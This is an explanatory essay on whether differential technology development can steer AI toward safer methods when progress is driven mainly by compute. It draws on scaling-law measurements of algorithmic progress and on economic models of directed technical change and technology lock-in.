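# Can differential technology development steer AI when progress is mostly driven by compute?

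## What differential technology development is and what steering AI would require

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by influencing the order in which inventions arrive. Its advocates want inventions that lower a risk to arrive before, or instead of, those that raise it. For artificial intelligence, the practical question is whether early investment in safer methods could lead developers to adopt them. A safer method is a way of building or training AI that makes the system easier to understand, predict or correct than the leading alternative does.

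People who are hopeful about differential technology development usually point to solar power. Governments subsidised panels while they were far too expensive to compete, the price fell as factories made more, and solar now competes with fossil fuels. AI may not work that way, because much of its progress has come from developers spending more on computing power. A company that can outspend everyone on chips may have little reason to care which method had an early lead.

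### From Bostrom's proposal to a typology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on how humanity might destroy itself or ruin its long-term prospects. Nielsen (2024) reprints the passage with commentary in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom began from the view that bans on commercially attractive technologies tend to be broken. The world can tolerate some violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could destroy humanity. He thought people could still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore advised slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, that meant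 developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

In a 2019 restatement, which Nielsen also quotes, Bostrom changes the wording from implementing technologies to developing them, and gives priority to those that raise or lower existential risk. The strategy doesn't depend on permanently stopping any technology. *Differential technological development*, a short primer, reproduces Bostrom's argument from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even if every feasible technology eventually gets built, it matters when, by whom and in what setting.

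*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, 2022) reworked the idea for research funders and regulators. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a different term but makes much the same argument. Sandbrink and colleagues consider how one technology changes the risk from another, whereas Bostrom sorted technologies into dangerous and beneficial. Acting on their approach requires some ability to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing, and they judge that people sometimes have both. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology, which Sandberg explains with examples in a book chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*.

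Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. The obvious example in AI is alignment, which tries to give a system goals that fit human intentions. Sandberg wants a working alignment method before very powerful AI arrives.

Defensive technologies limit the harm a risky technology can do without changing the technology itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives AI systems for cyberdefence as an example and suggests that governments spread them widely, for instance by subsidising the computing power needed to run them.

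Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international body to develop advanced AI. The body would work on new architectures that are safe by design, while restricting the training of today's "black-box" models, whose inner workings even their makers struggle to understand.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because the basic car stays the same, but one could as easily call them safety technologies because carmakers build them into the car. A filter that screens an AI model's answers is just as hard to classify.

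Defensive technology has its own following. *Beyond Defensive Technology* traces one strand, "def/acc" (defensive acceleration), to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology in a lightly regulated world, because the defences would have to work in every domain that matters, and a single weapon of mass destruction without a good counter would defeat the plan. This seems a sound objection to relying on defence alone, though the paper grants that defence could avert some risks. The solar comparison applies to safety technologies and substitutes because they change how developers build AI, which better cyberdefence does not do.

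### Compute, scaling laws and the price of safety

Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run a model. The word also refers to the chips that perform those calculations. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, which may number in the billions, until its output fits the data well.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute, data and parameters behind it. In a stripped-down version the error E falls as a power of compute C:

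E = A × C^(−b)

The constant A reflects how good the method is to begin with, and b reflects how much it gains from scale. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would cut the remaining error by about 11%. Developers can use this relationship to estimate what a larger budget will buy before spending it.

The corresponding regularity for manufactured goods is the experience curve, in which the cost of a unit falls as cumulative production grows. Sandberg says the price of solar modules drops 20% with each doubling of the total shipped. At that rate, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the price to about 11% of its starting level.

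The two curves look alike, but they have different inputs. Every solar panel sold makes the next one cheaper without making coal power cheaper, so early buyers were helping to lower the price of solar power alone. Owners of chips can use them to train AI with whatever method they prefer, so cheaper or more plentiful chips won't necessarily favour the safer method.

Safer methods may also be more expensive or perform worse. The extra expense or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer is called the safety tax. When the tax is extra compute, it can be expressed as a compute penalty, the factor of extra training compute that the safer method needs to match its rival. A penalty of three means the safer method needs three times as much compute for the same result. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* acknowledges that its preferred architectures would carry a safety tax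 and that there isn't yet much empirical evidence for them. It proposes an agreement that prevents anyone from building the less safe alternatives that avoid the tax.

### Replacing the leading method or adding to it

Safety research can change what developers build in two ways. On the replacement route, a safer method displaces the leading one, as solar might displace coal. On the add-on route, researchers develop a safety technique that works with whichever method leads.

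Growth in compute threatens replacement more directly. The safer method's developers can buy chips too, but they could still fall behind if their rivals have more money or a method that makes better use of scale. Suppose early funding has made a safer method efficient enough to match its rival with a fifth of the compute. A competitor can cancel that lead by training the rival method with five times as much compute.

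Differences in how the methods scale take longer to show and are harder to undo, and even a small difference in the exponent eventually outweighs a large head start. If b in the formula above is 0.05 for the safer method and 0.06 for the rival (both numbers are invented), and the safer method again starts with its fivefold advantage, the two draw level once both use about 3,000 times as much compute as at the start. After that, the safer method carries a compute penalty that grows with every further increase in compute. The difference in the exponent may be too small to notice in early experiments.

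An add-on technique avoids this race, because improving the underlying model also improves the combined system. The technique can still fail if it stops working on larger models, becomes expensive, or arrives after developers have settled on designs that don't accommodate it. Sandberg quotes a security engineering maxim that security should be "built in, not bolt-on", and illustrates it with permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Although the order to use them was clear, the military resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and some units may have set every code to zeros.

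That story favours replacement, but a rule of thumb in the same chapter favours add-ons. The rule is that research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists, because wholly new tools may take too long or never catch on. In AI that core is the leading method, and add-on techniques build on it while new architectures do not. However, an add-on that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful and more attractive to scale up, a problem that substitutes largely avoid. Nielsen and others have argued that some alignment work has plausibly hastened superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and may have done net harm.

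### Whether markets would pay for safety

Solar panels had buyers even when they were expensive, if only because governments paid part of the price. It is less clear who would buy safer AI. Nielsen's notes are useful mainly for explaining when customers can push companies to make products safer. They describe a "safety loop" that works well when a product's risks fall promptly and visibly on the person who buys it. For example, the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had three crashes in its first year, and no outside body had to persuade airlines that this was bad for business. The aircraft never really recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer ones.

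The loop works badly when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, spreads thinly over many people or is hard to measure. Economists would call much of this an externality, a cost that the buyer and seller don't bear, though Nielsen thinks the word covers too little. For acid rain and the ozone hole, societies had to build arrangements outside the market. AI poses some risks that the loop handles well and some that it doesn't. A customer whose AI assistant deletes the wrong files will complain or switch to a competitor, so the developer has a strong reason to fix the fault. A customer has much less reason to pay extra for a system that is slightly less likely to contribute to a catastrophe ten years from now, when most of the benefit would go to other people. On this reasoning, the market will supply the kinds of safety that make a product better to use and undersupply the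 rest. Nielsen relies on a handful of well-known cases, which aren't enough to determine how large the shortfall would be.

Public funding or regulation could close the gap if officials can tell which technologies deserve support, but Nielsen also doubts that they can. A missile shield may make a country readier to strike first by protecting it from retaliation, even though the shield looks defensive. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it might help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way. Existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are often easy to classify. It is much harder to judge the long-run effects of new technologies, which the strategy is supposed to manage. Nielsen proposes that people from varied backgrounds reassess each line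 of work regularly and independently.

Sandberg is more hopeful because people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer. But according to the same chapter, the strategy suits general-purpose technologies less well, because their effects are varied and hard to predict. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. The problem is milder for a narrow goal, such as making a model's reasoning easier to inspect, than for a broad one, such as "beneficial AI".

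### What would have to be true

For early investment to make safer AI win in the way that solar did, three conditions would have to hold:

1. The direction of research responds to money and rules.
2. An early lead compounds, so that the safer method keeps gaining after the special support ends.
3. Growth in compute does not erase that lead.

Funding may be able to steer academic research. Sandberg remarks that such research follows funding readily, "perhaps too readily", and that a project needs only one willing funder, so a promising safety technology can survive even if everyone else misjudges it. But companies do most of the work on the largest AI models, and a research grant gives them little incentive because it is small compared with their own budgets. Governments might have more influence through chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that policymakers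 allocate compute to projects that reduce risk. Rules can also target the riskier method. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, and points out that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that they may never have been properly explored, even though no law forbade them.

According to Sandberg, a technology that arrives first can compound its lead by attracting investment, setting the standards that later entrants must meet, gathering users and shaping regulations. This pattern, which economists call path dependence, is real, but today's leading AI method already has all these advantages. Solar power also had an entrenched rival, which it overcame with the help of costs that kept falling. A safer AI architecture would need a comparable source of improvement that its rival couldn't share. An add-on technique has an easier time because it can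 use the standards and tools already developed for the leading method.

Of these conditions, only the one about compute has no close parallel in solar's history. It is strictest when a safer method is meant to replace the existing one, because the safer method must stay competitive at every scale developers can afford. An add-on technique only has to keep working, with tolerable overhead, as models grow. How demanding the condition is in practice depends on how much of AI's progress has come from compute, how much has come from better algorithms, and whether their contributions can be separated.

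## Measurements of what drives AI progress

Since 2020, developers of the leading language models (AI systems that learn by predicting text) have increased their training compute about fivefold a year. This figure comes from *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Better algorithms also contributed to progress, but they are harder to count than chips, so researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by the compute it saves.

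The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old method needs 10^20 operations to reach some score and a new method needs 10^19, the gain is ten. "Algorithm" here covers everything about training except the compute itself, including the model's architecture and how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data.

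*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025; since revised) defines the efficiency gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C). Many estimates instead treat the gain as a single number.

To see when f(C) changes with scale, suppose both methods follow the simple scaling law E = A × C^(−b), each with its own constant A and exponent b. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

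f(C) = K × C^(1 − b_old / b_new)

K is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with the budget, so the algorithm is scale-dependent.

### Estimates from historical models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who compared existing models. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests, along with each model's release date, number of parameters and quantity of training data. They began with a published scaling law based on parameters (N) and data (D), and added a term for time:

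N_eff = N × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the release year, Y₀ is a reference year and g is the yearly rate of improvement. A model released later therefore behaves as if it had more parameters than it does. The same adjustment applies to data, with its own rate. Ho and colleagues fitted these rates to the historical results and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

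Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. (Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012–2023, the span of the data.) Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Compute supplied a little under two-thirds of the combined growth, measured in logarithms because the two factors multiply. In a separate calculation that averaged each factor's contribution to better predictions, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement.

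Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000 figure. No comparison in their data showed a gain that large, and they warned that some innovations might help only at large scale. Their equation also assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. In an Epoch AI overview, one of the paper's authors reports a critique by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and concedes that this objection may be devastating. By contrast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into one scale and found faster rates of improvement than earlier work had. The overview's best guess, which includes better data and later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80%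 interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to predict each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from its training compute, release period and developer. The best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The paper attributes 80–90% of performance differences among the most capable models to compute.

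Better methods matter more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, which is probably one reason using AI has become cheaper. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. So there is plenty of room for better methods, at least in small models.

Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute for many proprietary models, but compute was still the dominant factor when they excluded those models. I think a more important limitation is that their sample begins in late 2022, years after the field adopted its present architecture. The regression therefore measures how much developers gained from extra compute when they already had a method that could make good use of it.

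### Rebuilding the gain by experiment

That architecture, the Transformer, was introduced in 2017 and processes the words of a passage in parallel. Before it, the strongest language models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text in sequence and keep a running memory of what they have read. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small versions of both to find which changes had produced the historical gain.

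The first experiments were ablations, which reverse one ingredient of a training recipe and measure how much more compute the model then needs. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most ingredients made little difference. Without a newer way of encoding word order, the model needed 1.44 times as much compute. The factor was 1.17 for a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input), 1.67 for the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and just under 2 for moving and simplifying the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range.

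The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from LSTMs, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the full modern recipe was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T and so exaggerate how much engines have improved. Including generous published estimates for innovations they could not test brings the small-scale total to about 76-fold. The historical estimate is still roughly 290 times as large.

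Gundlach and colleagues next varied scale, training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuning the learning rate for each family. They subtracted the error that no model could remove, then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A "retro" Transformer, without several improvements made after 2017, had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements barely changed it.

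Putting the LSTM and modern Transformer exponents into the formula for f(C) gives a gain that grows as C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In direct measurements, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent change in how developers divide their compute. An influential 2020 rule, known as Kaplan scaling, called for putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 called for increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at moderate compute budgets but diverge at large ones. The estimate for this change comes from published formulas and assumes that developers followed the older rule, which is unclear for many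 models.

Extrapolating to a typical large budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the logarithmic gain. The total gain might be only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations. The historical estimate is still 6.5 times larger than the 3,360-fold gain, and better data or many small innovations could explain the difference. Some commentators quote a figure above 20,000 from an earlier version of the paper, but that figure was for a larger compute budget.

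The total depends on a long extrapolation, to a 2023 budget tens of thousands of times larger than the biggest experiment. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured result at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and comparable work on LSTMs might have improved their slope. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in all these sensitivity tests, so that conclusion is more robust than the estimate of the total.

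### The choice of reference algorithm

When an algorithm's gains depend on scale, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with a growing budget and no new ideas. In such a model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many subnetworks.

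The developer's efficiency gain grows about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because larger budgets keep widening the Transformer's advantage, but it stays at about twofold when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A statistical study that starts with LSTMs can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody invented anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, criticizes the eight-month halving time on these grounds and estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total perhaps tenfold.

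The constant twofold gain is a simplification. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the mixture-of-experts advantage grew with compute, one estimating a sevenfold advantage at 10^22 operations and the other twentyfold at 10^20. If either is right, the developer would make some progress relative to an ordinary Transformer. Measured progress would still depend on the choice of reference, and this applies to safer methods too. A new architecture could improve every year against an obsolete baseline without getting any closer to the method companies currently use.

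### How much came from better data

Most of these measurements provide little information about how much data contributes to progress. Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Yet developers have moved from loosely filtered web pages to carefully selected text and examples written by other AI models.

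An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the contributions of newer data and newer model recipes. The experimenters took a public model recipe and a public data set from successive years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Improving both together gave about 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over the period, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

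This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the LSTM experiments, because the comparison starts in 2019, after the switch to Transformers, and so leaves out the largest architectural change. Both sets of experiments find modest gains from later changes to the model, at least at small scale. The benchmarks may also favour data chosen for educational value, so a different test could give a different split.

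The result could also change with scale. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, but a very large model may learn more from a larger, less filtered dataset. Forethought cites work in which filtering helped at small compute budgets and hurt at large ones. Many changes to model recipes also keep large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and small experiments capture almost none of that benefit.

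Newer data mostly helped old and new recipes alike. If that holds more widely, better data, like cheaper chips, does not by itself favour either a safer method or its rival.

### The compute needed to find an algorithm

Developing algorithms also takes compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and the computing capacity of the hardware.

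The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without a full training run. Among the rest, development compute grew 2.53-fold a year. Even so, about half of the innovations would have fit within a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half within a limit of eight Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

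Barnett counted published experiments, so the figures miss failed attempts, innovations that companies keep secret, and much of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in large models. But researchers facing a compute cap would probably economise, so the published experiments may have used more compute than they needed.

Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies for which it had estimates, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between development and serving users.

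Recognising an algorithm's value may therefore take much more compute than inventing it. Forethought argues that scale-dependent algorithms become easier to spot as compute budgets grow, because their advantage eventually outweighs poor tuning. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a poorly tuned version would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

### Reasoning models and the newest compute figures

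Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Progress sped up after reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of improvement came from later training and more compute for reinforcement learning, without a new pretraining run.

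Reasoning models are hard to classify as progress from algorithms or from compute. Epoch AI's overview estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, which suggests an algorithmic advance. But the technique also gave developers another way to use compute, both in training and each time the model answers. Epoch AI considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Forethought suspects that the technique depends on scale, because weak models usually succeed too rarely to learn from their successes, but it finds no conclusive measurement. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis. When they included these models, they found that frontier progress depended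 less on training compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

Growth in compute may also slow. The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading companies' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's supply, which Epoch AI points out they cannot do indefinitely. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects these to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

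### Three meanings of "compute-driven"

The claim that compute drives AI progress could mean that extra compute improves models directly, that developers need compute to find better algorithms, or that better algorithms help only with enough compute.

The claim about direct improvement holds up well for frontier models from before reasoning became common. It is weaker for small models, and the contribution of reinforcement learning is unsettled. Where the claim holds, it gives a rough way to convert a compute penalty into a delay. If leading developers increase training compute fivefold a year, a safer method that always needs three times as much compute for the same performance is about eight months behind. If growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, the same method is about 14 months behind. Slower compute growth would make it harder for rivals to overcome a safer method's early advantage by using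 more compute, but it would also lengthen the delay from any remaining penalty.

The discovery of new AI techniques depends only partly on compute. Barnett's catalogue shows that researchers with modest hardware invented many of the techniques in today's models. Large budgets matter more for testing which ones still work at scale, and an academic group working on a safer method may not be able to afford those tests.

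The evidence best supports the view that some of the most important algorithms need large amounts of compute to produce large gains, although the size of this effect is very uncertain. This dependence also means that progress can't be neatly divided into a share from algorithms and a share from compute. The Transformer's extra advantage at large scale required both the architecture and the compute, so it can't be attributed to just one of them. Growth in compute may also have drawn researchers towards algorithms that work well at large scale.

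Funders of a safer method would therefore learn more by training it at several sizes and comparing its slope with that of the current leading method than by running a single small experiment. This need not be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Such a test could reveal a large difference in slope early, but their sensitivity figures show that it would do little to establish the exact penalty at frontier scale.

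## Economic models of how research chooses a direction

A method that scales well still needs people to improve it, and most researchers choose work that pays. Economists have modelled that choice for decades, first for labour and capital and more recently for clean and dirty energy. The best-known argument that a temporary intervention can permanently change the direction of research comes from the energy models.

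### From Hicks to directed technical change

John Hicks suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways of using less of it. If wages rise, for instance, inventors look for labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation.

Firms' choice of research direction proved awkward to model. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, reviews the attempts of the 1960s, in which each firm chose how much to improve the productivity of labour and how much to improve that of another input. These firms maximised the current rate at which their costs fell, which is an odd goal for a company. Letting them maximise long-run profit instead left the equations with no sensible solution, because a firm that could expand its inputs and its technology together would have increasing returns. Later growth theorists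 avoided this problem by separating inventors from users. An inventor holds a temporary monopoly on a new machine and rents it to ordinary firms, and the expected monopoly profit pays for the research.

In the theory of directed technical change, inventors can also choose which technology to improve. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two main forces. The price effect, which corresponds to Hicks's idea, draws research towards scarce inputs, because whatever they produce sells for more. The market-size effect draws it towards abundant inputs, because an invention that works with them has more users. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace another.

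### Clean and dirty inputs

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied this theory to climate policy. In its model, an economy makes its final product from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Producing each input requires workers, who can move freely between the two sectors, and machines that can be used only in that input's sector.

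At the start of each period, every scientist picks a sector and tries to improve one of its machines. A success raises the machine's quality by a fixed proportion and earns the scientist a patent for one period. The next scientist to work on that machine starts from the improved version, but improvements to dirty machines don't carry over to clean ones.

Scientists go wherever they expect more profit, so everything depends on this ratio:

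Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

The subscripts c and d stand for clean and dirty. Π is the expected profit from research, η is the chance that an attempt succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers in the sector, and A is the average quality of the sector's machines in the previous period. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production relies on machines rather than labour. When the ratio is above one, clean research has the higher expected profit.

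The term with prices is the price effect, and the term with workers is the market-size effect. The last term is the direct-productivity effect, meaning that a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.

Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. The direct-productivity effect then halves the relative reward for clean research. But the clean input is also scarcer and sells for more, and in this model the price effect doubles the reward. The two cancel, apart from small changes within the period, which leaves the market-size effect to settle the matter:

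Π_c / Π_d ≈ (η_c / η_d) × (A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the clean input cuts relative demand for it by about 3%.

When ε is above 1, the exponent is positive and research earns more in the more advanced sector. Buyers prefer that sector's cheaper product, workers move there to make it, and a larger workforce needs more machines. With α at 1/3 and ε at 3, clean machines of half the quality attract only 40% as many workers as dirty ones, and clean research earns about 40% as much. If ε is 10, clean research earns less than 2% as much. Without intervention, every scientist therefore works on dirty machines and the gap widens indefinitely.

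### What it costs to redirect research

A government can reverse this by subsidizing the profits from clean research. While the subsidy lasts, clean machines improve and dirty ones do not. Once the clean machines are far enough ahead, scientists keep choosing to work on them without the subsidy, because the market-size effect now favors clean technology.

Acemoglu and colleagues give formulas for the smallest subsidy that will work and for how long it must last. The example below applies those formulas to an invented case in which clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. The other values come from the paper's calibration: α is 1/3, ε is 3, research is equally likely to succeed in either sector, and it improves a sector's machines by 10% every five years.

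Clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research, so the government must at first add 160% to clean profits to persuade a scientist who expects everyone else to stay in the dirty sector. It can reduce the subsidy as the gap closes, to about 7% in the final five years, and stop once clean machines are a little over 2% better than dirty ones.

If the government waits, dirty machines keep improving in the meantime:

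| Delay before the subsidy starts | Initial subsidy, as a share of clean profits | Years of subsidy | Years from today until it ends |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 160% | 40 | 40 |
| 10 years | 235% | 50 | 60 |
| 20 years | 332% | 60 | 80 |
| 40 years | 619% | 80 | 120 |

Each year of delay adds a year of catching up, so the subsidy ends two years later. The initial subsidy rate rises faster still with delay. Even if the programme started today, it would last 40 years, which is long for a subsidy described as "temporary".

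Closer substitutes make a given gap harder to overcome. With ε at 10, the same twofold gap would require an initial subsidy of more than 10,000%, though for only 45 years. But Acemoglu and colleagues find a smaller subsidy in their climate simulation when ε is 10, because they infer the technology gap from the observed shares of fossil and non-fossil energy. If buyers switch that readily, a small gap is enough to explain why fossil fuels dominate.

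In those simulations, with ε at 10 and a very low discount rate, waiting ten years to act does as much harm as cutting consumption by 8.5% in every period. But with ε at 3 and a higher discount rate, meaning that people care less about the future, the optimal policy leaves research in the dirty sector for about 50 years.

### When redirecting research does not end the harm

A temporary subsidy can redirect research whenever ε is above 1, but people may keep using more of the dirty input afterwards. This happens if ε is below 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is 1/3. At or above that threshold, the inputs are strong substitutes. With the same α and ε at 3, each doubling of clean quality eventually halves the output of the dirty input.

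When ε is between 1 and 1.5, the clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes. If ε is 1.25, each doubling of clean quality eventually raises dirty output by about 12%, even though nobody is improving dirty machines. Clean progress lowers the cost of the final product, which the economy also uses to build machines for the dirty sector. The dirty input also becomes relatively scarce, which raises its price and keeps it profitable to produce. A temporary subsidy therefore changes what scientists work on but doesn't prevent the environmental disaster, so the government needs a permanent policy.

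When ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Scientists then start with the lagging sector on their own and later divide their time between the two. A temporary subsidy has no lasting effect. The economy can't grow without more of the dirty input, so averting the disaster requires an end to growth.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that makes existing machines less polluting instead of replacing them. This is close to the add-on route for AI safety. They find that subsidies for such research have to be permanent, because reducing a machine's pollution doesn't make it less attractive to improve the machine itself. In this model, nobody has a commercial reason to keep developing add-ons once the subsidies end.

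Even when the clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, the best policy in the 2012 model combines the research subsidy with a tax on the dirty input. The tax cuts pollution now, while the subsidy changes what people will be able to produce later. A government using only the tax would have to set it much higher, initially 40 times higher in one simulation. Campiglio, Spiganti and Wiskich (2023) say this literature usually recommends a rising carbon tax with a generous but temporary research subsidy.

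### Lock-in among buyers

Past purchases can also lock a market into one technology. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an obsolete one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order and buy once each, and every purchase makes the chosen technology more attractive to later buyers.

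Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer's natural preference is worth 10 units and that each earlier purchase of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. As long as the two technologies are within 10 purchases of each other, everyone follows their own preference and the lead wanders at random. Once A is 11 ahead, even people who prefer B buy A, so its lead can only grow. On average, one technology gets this far ahead after about 121 purchases. Nobody can predict which one it will be, and it may not be the one that would have served people better in the long run.

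A subsidy's effect depends on when it starts. A standing subsidy of 2 units for A, offered from the first purchase, raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 59%. If B has already won and leads by 50, the same subsidy has no effect. The subsidy would have to be more than 40 units to win back the buyers who prefer A, and more than 60 to win over the rest.

Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should intervene early to support it. He also points out that a technology's eventual merits may be hard to judge, and that exploring many unknown ones is costly. In his model, early action is powerful whether or not the government has chosen well, so an early subsidy could lock in the wrong method.

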